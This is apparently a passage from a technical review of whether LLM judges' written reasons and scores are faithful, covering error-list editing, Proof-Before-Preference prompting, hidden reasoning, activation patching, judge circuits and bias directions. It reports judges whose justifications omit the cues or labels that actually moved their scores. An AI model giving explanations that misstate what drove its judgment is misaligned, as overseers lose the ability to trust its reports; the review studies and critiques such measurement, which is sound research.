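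Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result on the same question shows another weakness of the score. All three concepts had an effect of 0.03, so there was hardly anything to explain, yet the score was 0.45, with an interval from −0.18 to 1.00. Putting the effects on a common scale within each question magnifies tiny differences between them. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) warns about the same problem. It makes sense to check that at least one concept has a substantial effect before using the score.

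The method could be applied to a judge with few changes, but the number of runs grows quickly. For a summary with ten concepts, removing each one once and running every version 50 times, including the original, takes 550 runs. The rewrites can also change more than intended, as the edits in *RewardExplainer* did. The method can only test listed concepts. For a judge, the list has to include the labels, the order of the responses and anything else in the prompt, because a list drawn only from the text being judged would miss the influences that the cue studies found.

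## Does the score follow from the written reasons?

When a judge writes its reasons before its score, those reasons are part of the input for the score. An evaluator can therefore change the reasons, keep the text being judged the same, and have the judge produce the score again. If the score doesn't change, the judge may not have been using the reasons at all. This test wouldn't work on a human grader, who would remember the original reasons.

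### Editing a judge's list of errors

Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, ran the test on judges that list errors before scoring. Each entry in the list quotes part of the text, explains what is wrong with it and gives a severity from 1 to 5. The judge then picks one of five overall scores, from "Unacceptable" to "Excellent". The test has four steps:

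1. The judge reads a text and writes its list and score.
2. The evaluator edits the list.
3. The judge receives the same text with the edited list in place of its own, and writes a new score.
4. The evaluator counts how often the new score differs from the old one.

Some edits raise or lower every severity by one or two points. Others use a language model to make the explanations sound harsher or milder, or change both the severities and the wording. The evaluator can also delete errors or add invented ones, each with a random severity and assigned to a random part of the text. The most drastic edit adds a critical error covering the whole text, with the maximum severity and an explanation that it "completely compromises the quality of this text".

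The judges were Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B, all open models from 2024 that write no hidden reasoning. They rated stories from HANNA and news summaries from SummEval and QAGS. For the share of scores that changed, the table shows the range across the three judges.

| Edit to the list | HANNA | SummEval | QAGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severities lowered by 2 | 21–35% | 22–48% | 21–42% |
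| Severities raised by 2 | 22–57% | 28–68% | 21–60% |
| Wording two levels milder | 34–59% | 39–47% | 19–32% |
| Wording two levels harsher | 19–20% | 33–60% | 8–29% |
| Severities and wording lowered by 2 | 65–93% | 55–86% | 43–56% |
| Severities and wording raised by 2 | 26–75% | 61–79% | 36–59% |
| One error deleted | 6–28% | 22–49% | 34–37% |
| One error added | 7–26% | 23–38% | 19–36% |
| Critical error added | 19–44% | 50–71% | 24–51% |

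Many of these rates are surprisingly low. After the critical error, every judge left at least 56% of its story scores unchanged. When Nemotron checked SummEval summaries for factual errors, deleting all but one of the errors it had listed changed only 32–37% of its scores. Deleting errors should raise the score, but it lowered the score in about 1–3% of cases, and in up to 18% for some judges and criteria.

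Terentowicz and colleagues conclude that the judges respond more to how serious an explanation sounds than to its severity number. Their figures support this when the edit makes errors milder. Across all judges and datasets, and for changes of one or two points, milder wording changed more scores than lower numbers did in 15 of 18 comparisons, but harsher wording changed more scores than higher numbers did in only 7 of 18.

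### What an unchanged score can mean

A judge that scores an edited list of errors can still read the text. Suppose the judge of the news summary lists the wrong date as an error, and an evaluator deletes that entry. The wrong date is still in the summary, so an unchanged score could mean that the judge ignored its list or that it noticed the date again. The test with the planted critical error is also ambiguous, because the error's explanation names no actual fault and a careful judge that rereads the text should reject it.

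Models can respond to reasons that someone else supplies. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), language models rated how plausible answers to commonsense questions were, and arguments for or against an answer moved many of the ratings in the expected direction. Those arguments had some content for a model to assess, whereas the planted critical error was only an assertion.

An evaluator can edit both the list and the text to separate their effects. The expected ratings below are invented, but the overall rise of 0.51 matches the earlier example.

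| | Error in the list | Error deleted from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date in the summary | 3.38 | 3.46 |
| Correct date in the summary | 3.75 | 3.89 |

Deleting the entry alone raises the rating by 0.08, while correcting the summary alone raises it by 0.37. Most of the date's effect therefore reaches the score directly from the text. The written reason is still accurate, because the wrong date did lower the score. The test shows whether a judge uses its written reasons, but a judge that fails it can still give a faithful explanation that lists exactly the errors that determined its score.

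A low rate of change can also result from the limits of the scale. A text that already has the lowest score can't go lower, and the averages in the table include such texts. This may partly explain why Nemotron changed 93% of its story scores when the errors became two points milder in both number and wording, but only 26% when they became two points more severe. An unchanged score may also be reasonable after minor errors are deleted if the remaining error is serious.

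Whole-number scores also hide small shifts. In the example, the most likely rating could stay at 3 while the expected rating rises from 3.38 to 3.46. *TrustJudge* (2025) attributes contradictions between judges' ratings and their pairwise choices to this kind of information loss, and uses the probabilities to reduce these contradictions. Terentowicz and colleagues tested open models, so they could have compared expected ratings in the same way.

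Random variation would have the opposite effect, making the list look more influential than it is. The study reports no control in which the judge scores its own unedited list twice. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) sampled ratings ten times from each of 12 judges and found that at least one in five ratings differed from the judge's most frequent rating. At that level, two runs on the same text would disagree about a third of the time, which is roughly how often deleting all but one error changed Nemotron's scores.

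But the study's judges seem to have been more consistent than that. Deleting an error from its list changed only 6% of Nemotron's story scores, and on SummEval the edit with the least effect changed 13–18% of scores, depending on the judge. Rerunning a judge without an edit should not change many more scores than this, unless editing the list makes the judge more consistent.

Given these points, the rates in the table show that a reader can't assume the score would improve if a listed error were removed from the list, but they can't measure how unfaithful the explanations are. Writing reasons may still be useful. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that judges generally became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without explaining it first. The extra text may help by giving the model more computation, whether or not the model uses the particular reasons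 it wrote.

### Errors that the score misses

A simpler way to look for a mismatch is to plant an error in the text and, if the score doesn't fall, check whether the explanation mentions the error. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, with judges that are now obsolete. They used GPT-4 Turbo to plant errors such as wrong facts, spelling mistakes and faulty calculations in its own answers, and people checked the results.

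When GPT-4 Turbo was asked to judge answers and explain its scores, planting errors in the answers left its score unchanged for 57% of long-form answers, 54% of factual answers and 25% of reasoning answers. Edits that should not have affected the score left it unchanged in 71% of cases, so the judge changed its score only moderately more often for errors than for harmless edits.

Doddapaneni and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 Turbo look for reported mistakes in the explanations for flawed answers whose scores had not fallen. It found few, so the judges had usually neither mentioned the planted error nor lowered the score for it. The true number of mismatches between explanation and score may be even lower, because this check also counted explanations that mentioned some other mistake.

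More recent judges still sometimes name an error without deducting enough for it. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares judges with experts who graded students' mathematics. In two of its worked cases, the judge identifies the student's key error but gives too high a score. The paper suggests that the judge has less trouble finding errors than applying the marking scheme, although a few selected cases can't show how common this is.

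An evaluator can catch such mismatches without running the judge again. Zhang and colleagues gave a second model explicit rules for checking explanations. If the judge fails an answer on a criterion, the explanation must identify at least one missing, contradicted or insufficient part. If the judge passes the answer, the explanation must support every required part. For ratings from 0 to 10, the number must reasonably match how far the answer satisfies the criterion according to the explanation. The second model must not mark a pair as inconsistent just because it would have graded the answer differently.

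This check would probably catch a high score next to a serious criticism. But it would pass a judge that missed the error in both its reasons and its score, and it doesn't show whether the reasons or the decision came first. As described earlier, critiques written after the verdict usually passed this check more often than critiques written before it.

### Calculating the score from the reasons

One way to guarantee that a score follows from its reasons is to calculate it from them with a formula. *TIGERScore* (2023) describes a judge that lists mistakes and gives each one a penalty. The score is the sum of the penalties. If the judge takes off 3 points for a wrong date and 1 for a vague sentence, the score is −4, and deleting the wrong date from the list changes it to −1.

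The total is therefore completely faithful to the penalties. Terentowicz and colleagues' test would reveal nothing new here, because anyone can work out the result in advance. They note that scoring this way lowers agreement with human scores.

The formula doesn't explain where the penalties come from, though. A language model classified the date as a mistake and set the penalty at 3 points rather than 2. If a label giving the author's name made the model harsher, the model would list more mistakes or assign larger penalties, and the total would change with them. To explain a penalty, an evaluator has to use the same methods as for any other score, such as editing the text or swapping the label.

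Some formulas also depend heavily on a single decision. *The Confident Liar* (2026) scores a response from 1 to 3 on each of three aspects of its reasoning and adds the results, but if the judge flags a critical problem, the total becomes 0, even if it was 9. For a flagged response, an explanation that lists the three scores would be almost useless, since the reader needs to know why the judge raised the flag.

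A formula can also mislead the person testing an explanation, as a study of human graders shows. In *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026) analysed 400 gradings of student essays by ten tutors. The tutors marked each essay on ten criteria, for a total out of 40, and quoted passages as evidence. The researchers built a formula that reconstructs a score from the marks and quotations. Removing a criterion often changed the reconstructed score substantially, but removing quotations hardly did, so the researchers suggest that tutors may mainly use quotations to justify a decision after making it.

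The formula produces much of this difference. For each criterion, it averages the tutor's mark over the quoted passages, and every passage carries the same mark. If a tutor gives 3 out of 4 for plot and quotes four passages, the average is 0.75. Deleting three passages leaves the average at 0.75, and deleting the fourth reduces it to zero. The result would be the same whether or not the passages had influenced the tutor.

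A second result has a similar problem. Talsania and colleagues report that removing the three most important criteria reduced the reconstructed score by about 25% on average, compared with less than 1% for three unimportant ones. But they chose these groups by how much removing each criterion changed the reconstruction, so a difference was almost certain. They do say their results are not about what caused the tutors' decisions.

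Human judges may well have the same problem. Talsania and colleagues cite the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often can't accurately report what drove their judgments. With a language model, an evaluator can at least rerun the decision with different reasons, whereas these gradings only record what each tutor wrote once.

### Quotations that a reader can check

A judge can also support its reasons with quotations. In *Rate, Explain and Cite (REC)*, Hsu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three judges, with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters, to give a rating, an explanation and word-for-word quotations from the material the judged text was based on. They removed training examples whose quotations did not appear exactly in the source.

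For each judge model, two annotators then checked its work on 50 summaries of customer support conversations. They decided whether its ratings and explanations were correct and picked out the passages it should have quoted. The table shows the results for completeness. F1 combines the share of the model's quotations that the annotators also chose with the share of the annotators' choices that the model found, and 1 is a perfect score.

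| Judge | Correct ratings | Correct explanations | Quotations (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REC-70B | 96% | 96% | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% | 97% | 0.54 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98% | 99% | 0.46 |
| Mistral 7B | 92% | 97% | 0.04 |

Mistral 7B's results show why quotations are useful. Annotators accepted 97% of the model's explanations, but it almost never quoted the right evidence. A reader who saw only the explanations would have no reason to trust Mistral 7B less than REC-70B.

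A correct quotation shows that the source supports a reason, but not that the reason affected the rating. Hsu and colleagues also measure what they call faithfulness, but they use the term for whether the summary is true to the conversation rather than whether the explanation reflects the judge's decision.

### Fixing the evidence before the verdict

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, combine quotations with a fixed order of work. They call their method Proof-Before-Preference, and it has three turns:

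1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and supports each note with quotations. It may not give a verdict yet, and it can't edit the notes afterwards.
2. The judge uses only these notes to score each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion.
3. The judge combines the scores, normally with equal weights, into a verdict of one summary or the other, or a tie. It justifies the verdict in one sentence that refers to the notes.

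The judge can't invent evidence for a verdict it has already reached, but the notes could still be biased if the judge can see who wrote each summary. The published prompt also includes the document and both labelled summaries alongside the scoring instruction, so the rule about using only the notes seems to depend on the judge following it.

Tapwal and colleagues test whether a judge is cue-invariant, which means that neither its verdict nor its explanation changes when a cue changes and the texts stay the same. This extends the cue test from the previous section, which counts changed verdicts and mentions of the cue. They use five conditions:

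- Blind: the summaries have no labels.
- Truth: each summary has a correct label, which says whether a language model or a traditional summarising program wrote it.
- Flip: the two labels change places.
- Placebo: the labels look credible but contain no useful information.
- Reveal-After: the judge first sees the flipped labels, then the true ones.

Most of the experiments compare two paraphrases of the same summary, both written by the same language model, so there is little real difference between them. Two people each checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. Because a language model wrote both paraphrases, even the "true" labels in these experiments are arbitrary.

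Five small open models judged 1,000 pairs under three prompts. The direct prompt asks for a verdict followed by an explanation, the second tells the judge to consider the four criteria, and the third is Proof-Before-Preference. The ranges below cover all five judges.

| | Direct prompt | Criteria prompt | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties without labels | 0 | 710–840 | 824–937 |
| Ties with true labels | 0 | 76–215 | 825–925 |
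| Ties with flipped labels | 0 | 71–210 | 823–923 |
| Verdicts revised after the reveal | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |

With Proof-Before-Preference, judges called about as many ties as people did, and adding labels made almost no difference. With the criteria prompt, judges also recognised most ties when there were no labels, but far fewer when labels were added, so naming the criteria was not enough to keep the labels from affecting their judgments.

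A judge that always declared a tie would also look cue-invariant, so the method still needs to be tested on pairs where one summary is clearly better and the label favours the other. Tapwal and colleagues did find that judges nearly always prefer language model summaries to those from traditional programs, but they don't say which prompt produced that result.

### Did the judges follow the labels?

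The study reports no confidence intervals, which matters little for its largest differences. With 1,000 independent pairs, the standard error of a percentage is at most 1.6 points, so chance can't explain the gap between no ties and more than 800, though it could easily explain why a judge chose one summary 39 times and the other 36. The study also used only one version of each prompt, so confidence intervals wouldn't show how much the results depend on the exact wording.

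The main measure of label influence is the increase in verdicts that favour the label, divided by the total increase across all outcomes that became more common, including ties. This ratio does not measure how many verdicts changed. If the only change is towards the label, the ratio is 1.00 whether 5 or 500 more verdicts in 1,000 favour it. With true labels, Proof-Before-Preference reaches a ratio of 0.77 for Qwen2.5-7B from only 10 more choices in the label's favour and 3 more against it (10 / 13 = 0.77).

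The raw counts in this table are more informative. They show how often each judge chose summary 1 under the direct prompt. The language-model label was on summary 1 in the Truth condition and on summary 2 in the Flip condition.

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
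| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

A judge that followed the labels would switch to summary 2 when the labels were swapped. The swap had no effect on Mistral, Qwen or Zephyr. It made a difference of 20 percentage points for Gemma and 10 for Llama, which suggests that their labels had some influence, but both still preferred summary 1.

Tapwal and colleagues describe the direct prompt as strongly affected by true labels but hardly moved towards misleading ones. But the judges could not have known which labels were misleading, because the same model had written both summaries. The counts fit a fixed preference for summary 1 that appears whenever labels of this kind are present. They would also look like this if the labels had not been swapped in every prompt, and the paper describes the Flip condition inconsistently on this point.

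The criteria prompt gives a similar result. Swapping the labels changed how often a judge chose summary 1 by at most 2.2 points. So adding labels affected these judges a great deal, but which summary had which label mattered very little. Proof-Before-Preference still usefully protects against the effect of adding labels, but the study provides much less evidence that it stops judges from favouring a particular author.

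The Reveal-After results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Under the direct prompt, Mistral chose summary 1 in all 1,000 pairs with flipped labels, then revised 76% of its verdicts after seeing the true labels. If these were the same pairs, every revision moved away from summary 1, although the true labels favoured it. Perhaps the judge treated the correction as a sign that its first answer was wrong.

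The figures for explanations have problems too. The study measures how much an explanation changes between the Blind and Flip conditions when the verdict stays the same. It represents each explanation as a vector and calculates

drift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2.

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The reported drift of 0.75 to 0.81 would therefore mean a similarity of −0.50 to −0.62. Such a low similarity is very hard to believe for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries, which should share a topic and much of their vocabulary. The figures may instead be another measure the paper defines, the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold.

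The drift figures from another experiment are more believable. Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text and found drifts of 0.08–0.11 for Proof-Before-Preference, 0.14–0.18 for the direct prompt and 0.22–0.28 for the criteria prompt, which correspond to similarities between 0.84 and 0.44. The three prompts ranked in the same order when they made one summary sound more confident. On both tests, telling the judge to consider criteria made its explanations less stable than asking for a verdict directly.

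### Justifications written after hidden reasoning

Many current judges reason in hidden text before they write a visible justification, and they may choose the score there. The visible reasons would then only fit an existing decision, like an explanation requested after the score.

With an open-weight reasoning model, an evaluator can check when the score settles:

1. Save the hidden reasoning and the visible justification from one run.
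2. Insert the hidden reasoning into a new run, skip the justification and read the probabilities of each rating.
3. Do the same with both the hidden reasoning and the justification in place.
4. Compare the two expected ratings.

If the rating is 3.40 without the justification and 3.38 with it (again invented figures), the justification contributed almost nothing to the rating. It may still be faithful if it repeats the reasons that mattered in the hidden text, so the evaluator should also compare the two texts. Cutting the hidden reasoning short at earlier points would show when the model reached its rating. Tapwal and colleagues mention that Lanham and others used a measure of this kind for written reasoning in 2023.

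None of these steps is possible if the vendor hides the reasoning. An evaluator could send the judge an edited list of errors and ask for a new score, but the model would first produce new hidden reasoning about that list. A changed score would show that the list can influence the judge, but not that the original justification did. Terentowicz and colleagues' results don't cover this case, since none of their three judges reasons in hidden text.

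Proof-Before-Preference can't rule out an early decision either. A reasoning model could choose the better summary while preparing its first set of notes, before it gives a visible verdict, and then select quotations that support the choice. An evaluator could still remove the labels before the first turn and add them only when the judge starts scoring. If the verdicts changed, the judge would have used something other than its notes.

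## Tracing a score through the model's layers by intervention

An evaluator who has a judge's weights can change a value inside the model while it computes a score, let the rest of the computation run, and see whether the score changes. This tests whether that part of the model affected the score, without relying on the judge's written justification.

### Layers, heads and feed-forward blocks

A language model passes its prompt through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector of numbers, and every layer adds two things to it. The attention heads add information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block adds the result of a calculation on that token's vector alone. If h_l is the vector after layer l,

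h_l = h_{l−1} + a_l + m_l,

where a_l is the combined output of the layer's heads and m_l is the output of its feed-forward block. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the prompt's last token into probabilities for the next token. If the judge gives its rating first, those probabilities are the rating. Information about a wrong date in the middle of the prompt therefore has to reach the last token, and only attention heads can carry it there.

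### Activation patching

Activation patching looks for the parts of the model that carry this information. It works as follows:

1. Run the judge on a clean text and save its internal values.
2. Run it on a corrupted text that differs in one property, such as a date.
3. Run it on the corrupted text again, but replace one internal value with the saved one. This could be the output of one head or one feed-forward block at one token.
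4. Measure how much of the difference between the two scores comes back.

The usual measure is

effect = (X_patched − X_corrupt) / (X_clean − X_corrupt),

where X can be the expected rating or the difference between the log-probabilities of two ratings. An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean score.

In the news summary example, the expected rating is 3.89 with the correct date and 3.38 with the wrong one. Suppose that restoring the attention output of layer 14 at the last token raises the wrong-date summary's rating to 3.72 (an invented figure). This patch's effect is (3.72 − 3.38) / (3.89 − 3.38) = 0.67. If another patch lowers the rating to 3.28, its effect is −0.20.

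The measure becomes unreliable when the two scores are close. In the example, a patch that moves the rating by 0.03 has an effect of 0.06, but if the edit had changed the rating by only 0.04, the same movement would have an effect of 0.75. The two texts also have to line up token by token. This is easy when one date replaces another but hard when the edit involves a spelling mistake, because a misspelt word often splits into more tokens.

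### Reading intermediate layers and switching off heads

A second method, the logit lens, takes the vector at the last token after each layer and converts it into probabilities as if that layer were the last one. An evaluator can then see at which layer the ratings 1 to 5 become probable. The method changes nothing in the model, so it can't show what caused the score. It can also miss a rating that an earlier layer has already determined, if the rating is stored in a form that the final conversion can't decode.

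The third method switches off one head at a time by setting its output to zero. If this raises the wrong-date summary's rating, the head was helping to lower it. Zero may be an unusual output for that head, though, and could disturb later layers for reasons unrelated to the date. Some researchers therefore use the head's average output over many inputs instead of zero.

### From a planted error to a rating

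*Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) applied all three methods to Themis and Prometheus, two open judges that rate summaries from 1 to 5. Themis is fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B and Prometheus from Mistral-7B. Both have 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, with 32 heads in each.

GPT-4o inserted one error into each news summary. Four of the eight kinds of error affected the writing: a wrong preposition, a wrong tense, a spelling mistake and reordered text. The other four affected the content: a swapped name, a changed number or date, a pronoun with the wrong referent, and a negation or antonym.

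In Themis, all eight kinds of error influenced the rating by a similar route. At the changed word, restoring the feed-forward blocks in layers 0 to 5 had the largest effect. At the last token, the attention outputs in layers 13 to 15 had the largest effect, which suggests that they bring in information about the error. The effects of feed-forward blocks in later layers then increased up to the final layer. At the last token, the average effect of a feed-forward block was 0.010 in the layers before layer 15 and 0.151 from layer 15 onwards.

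Prometheus gave similar results up to the last layers, where restoring the final feed-forward block moved the rating away from its clean value. Vasava and Jiang interpret this block as correcting what earlier layers had written.

With the logit lens, the probability of the ratings was almost zero until about layer 22, then rose most steeply at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. These depths were the same for every kind of error and for a second set of news summaries. Vasava and Jiang conclude that the rating becomes fixed at these layers.

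The lens may show when the model prepares to write a number rather than when it starts to favor a particular rating. Suppose that at layer 20 the lens gives a probability of 0.0006 to a rating of 4 and 0.0002 to a rating of 3. Both ratings would seem absent, although 4 would already be three times as probable as 3. Comparing the ratings only with one another at each layer would help separate which rating the model favors from whether it is about to write one.

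The effects at the changed word are also ambiguous. The two summaries contain different words there, so any component that depends on the word will have a different value, whether or not it compares the word with the article. A useful control would also change the date in the article to match the altered summary. Components that only represent the date would still differ between the two versions, but components that detect a conflict should not.

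In Themis, layers 10 and 11 contained 30% of the heads that had a noticeable effect when switched off individually, almost five times the share expected if those heads were spread evenly across layers. The other 70% were elsewhere, so the effect was less concentrated than the paper's summary suggests. The summary describes a narrow band of heads in those two layers that produces the verdict. In Prometheus, layers 10 to 15 contained 40% of the heads with a noticeable effect, about twice the share expected from an even spread.

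Vasava and Jiang also examined Llama-3-8B before it was fine-tuned into Themis. It had the same band of attention effects around layer 13, and its ratings rose most steeply at layer 28. The average effect of its later feed-forward blocks was 0.131, close to Themis's 0.151. (The paper gives Themis's figure as 0.125 here, but that value is for swapped names alone.) The main change was below layer 15, where fine-tuning reduced the average effect from 0.056 to 0.010. Most of the route therefore seems to come from the underlying language model rather than from training as a judge.

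In *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, Liu, Mao and Wen (2025) found a similar depth for a different task. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether a document answered a query, and corrupted the prompt by replacing a relevant document with an irrelevant one. At the last token, attention had its largest effect at layer 15, both when the model assessed one document and when it compared two. This gives some support to the route in Themis, though both models belong to the Llama 3 family.

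Vasava and Jiang's results cover only errors that the judges noticed. They say in the main text that they kept pairs whose rating changed, and in the appendix that the expected rating had to move by at least 0.05 for the tests around the changed word. Only 25–40% of pairs with writing errors and 50–70% of those with content errors passed this second filter. The study therefore can't explain why a judge overlooked an error, which is often what someone disputing a high score wants to know.

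The prompts also told both judges to output only a number, and Prometheus needed five worked examples to do so reliably. For a judge that writes reasons first, quite different layers might matter at the last token.

### Scores that change with the output format

A judge can give apparently conflicting answers about the same text when prompts ask for different kinds of output. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma-3-12B read two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. It rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The example shows that an explanation of the rating may not explain the yes-or-no verdict, even though the two answers don't strictly contradict each other. A 3 is the middle of the scale, and the model might answer "Yes" only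 for pairs it would rate 4 or higher.

Feldhus and colleagues suspected that a judge evaluates the text in one part of the model, shared by all answer formats, and then converts the result into an answer in a different part for each format. They tested this on five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The five tasks covered grammar, logical inference, sentence similarity, the sentiment of Yelp reviews and the quality of responses to user prompts.

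The researchers looked for the connections between components that matter most, instead of patching single components. Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate connections for the grammar task, too many to test one by one, so they estimated each connection's effect. They multiplied the difference in the value it carries between the two inputs by the expected rating's sensitivity to that value. This takes only one forward and backward pass through the model per pair of texts. The highest-ranked connections form a circuit.

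They traced one circuit for a rating prompt and another for a classification prompt on the same texts. The components found in both circuits are the proposed shared evaluator, and those found in only one are specific to that format. In Gemma-3-12B's grammar circuits, 3 of 17 heads were shared, 9 appeared only for ratings and 5 only for yes-or-no answers.

To check the circuits, the researchers restored the connections to their clean values in order of rank. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring 200 connections or fewer recovered nearly all of the difference in expected rating, while restoring random connections recovered almost none. The method failed for Gemma-3-12B on Yelp reviews and response quality, where recovery stayed near zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, recovery rose slowly on the inference task and peaked at about 0.40 on Yelp reviews before falling.

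These tests compared very different texts. The Yelp pairs, for instance, each consisted of a five-star review and a one-star review. A circuit that separates those may not be the one that determines whether a text scores a 3 or a 4.

### Does the shared part only evaluate?

If the shared part is specialised for judging, removing it should damage judgments more than other abilities. Feldhus and colleagues set the outputs of its components to zero and gave the models general knowledge tests. As a control, they ran three trials in which they removed the same number of heads and feed-forward blocks, chosen at random from the rest of the model.

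Removing the shared part of Qwen2.5-7B lowered its accuracy on clinical knowledge questions from 78% to 48%, while random removals lowered it to 20% on average. In four of the five models, removing the shared part did less damage than random removals on almost every test. The exception was Gemma-3-12B, whose accuracy on the clinical questions fell from 79% to 18%, compared with 56% after random removals, so the components it uses for evaluation are evidently used for other tasks too.

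Without the control, a fall of 30 points would look like strong evidence against specialisation. But the random components could come from any depth, and some layers may be more important than others for every task. A control drawn from the same depths as the shared part would be fairer. For Gemma-3-27B, neither kind of removal made much difference, so the comparison provides little evidence about that model.

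The evidence that judgments collapse also comes from a different intervention than the evidence about knowledge. According to the appendix, the researchers tested judgments by replacing the values on the evaluator's connections with values from the corrupted text, but tested knowledge by setting whole components to zero. Replacing the values almost guarantees that the rating will move towards that of the corrupted text. Using the same intervention for both kinds of task would make the comparison more convincing.

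### Moving a judgment from one format to another

The most direct test of a shared evaluator is to copy its values from one format to another. Feldhus and colleagues saved these values while a model gave a text a high rating, then inserted them while the same model classified a bad text. If the values carry the judgment in a way that works in both formats, the classification should become positive. The table shows how often it did. An asterisk marks results from 26 pairs or fewer.

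| Model | Grammar | Inference | Similarity | Yelp reviews | Response quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100%* | 99% | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92%* | 4% | 5% | 31% | 41% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15% | 4% | 50% | 0% | 8%* |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 1% | 97% | 1% | 5%* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25%* | 4% | no result | 0% | 22%* |

More than 50% of answers changed in seven of the 24 cells, and five of those seven were for Qwen2.5-7B. In 11 cells, fewer than 10% changed. Feldhus and colleagues attribute most failures to the format-specific parts, particularly for inference, which has three possible labels. But Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on inference, and Qwen2.5-14B failed on similarity, where the answer is only yes or no.

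The paper acknowledges that a failure could also mean the shared components hold different information under the two formats. Another of its experiments makes this more likely. The researchers took the average difference between the components' values for good and bad texts, and added twice that difference while the model rated other texts. When the difference came from grammar ratings, Qwen2.5-7B's average rating on the inference task rose from 2.75 to 4.94. When it came from yes-or-no answers about similarity, the model's average similarity rating fell from 2.86 to 2.08. The other four models all averaged below 3.8 in this second test.

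The paper treats the second result as further evidence that separate parts of the model handle formatting. That result could equally mean that the judgment signal itself depends on the format, so that the problem extends beyond the final conversion. The experiments show that different formats share many components, but for most of these models they don't establish that those components represent a single judgment independent of the format.

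Pilot experiments by Liu and colleagues give some independent support for a late split between formats. When they asked the model to answer "document A" or "document B" instead of yes or no, the earlier layers behaved much as before, and the main differences appeared at the last token in later layers.

For someone who only wants a better score, the token probabilities are usually enough. Feldhus and colleagues tried reading the judgment from inside the model instead, which might avoid the format problem. They extracted a single number from one head in the shared part and compared it with human labels. The ordinary expected rating, computed from the token probabilities, agreed better with the labels in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset.

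### Why a circuit may not be the only one

A circuit that restores the score is sufficient under the conditions of the test, but another circuit might restore it just as well. Suppose two heads, A and B, both detect that the date is correct, and later layers raise the rating from 3.38 to 3.89 if they receive this signal from either head. Restoring either head alone then has an effect of 1. Two evaluators could report different circuits, one containing A and the other B, and both circuits would pass the test.

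Switching off heads can be misleading in the opposite way. With the correct date in place, switching off either head alone changes nothing because the other still works, although switching off both would lower the rating to 3.38. The same problem arises when a text has two errors, either of which is enough to keep the score down, and only one is corrected.

Liu and colleagues found signs of such backups. Removing the 20 heads with the largest effects at the document's tokens lowered the model's F1 score, an accuracy measure that penalizes both missed relevant documents and false alarms, only from 0.91 to 0.90. Removing 80 heads, the top 20 at each of four parts of the prompt, lowered the score to 0.47, about as bad as guessing, while removing 80 random heads left it at 0.91. The 80 chosen heads are important as a group, but Liu and colleagues don't claim that they are sufficient for the task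 or the smallest set that matters.

Tracing a circuit twice can also give different connections. When Feldhus and colleagues split the Yelp data for Gemma-3-12B in half, only 22% of the connections found in either half appeared in both. This overlap was well above chance but far from establishing a unique circuit. They cite work by Méloux and others on incompatible circuits that explain the same behaviour. They also repeated their tracing on two models with a different method of estimating effects. The results pointed to the same middle and late layers, which supports the circuit's general location more than the exact list of connections.

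Patching also combines values from two inputs, which may put the model in a state it never reaches on its own. The restored score could then depend on a route that plays no part in ordinary judging. For a single verdict, patching can therefore show that restoring certain components was enough to restore the score, but not that the judge reached its score through those components alone.

### Directions linked to bias

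Interventions can also target the influence of a cue, which justifications often fail to mention. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added seven kinds of cue to answers without changing their factual content. The cues included a model's name, a claim that the answer had been carefully revised, and a note about other reviewers' opinions. A note such as "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful" lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by an average of 1.56 points on a scale of 1 to 10.

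The researchers then compared the judge's internal vectors for the same answer with and without a cue, using cases in which the cue had changed the score by at least two points. From these they estimated a direction v for each kind of cue. They added a multiple of it to the judge's vector h at one layer:

h′ = h + αv.

Xu and colleagues tested three cues that lower scores. A positive α lowered the scores of answers without the cue, as the cue itself would have, and a negative α brought the scores of answers with the cue back close to their original level.

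In one control, random directions of the same size shifted the scores at most a tenth as much as the cue directions did, so the effect didn't come from disturbing the model in general. In a second, directions for the wrong cue shifted the scores 2 to 2.5 times less than the direction for the right cue, but 2.8 to 4.5 times more than random ones. Each direction therefore seems to contain something specific to its cue and something that the cues share.

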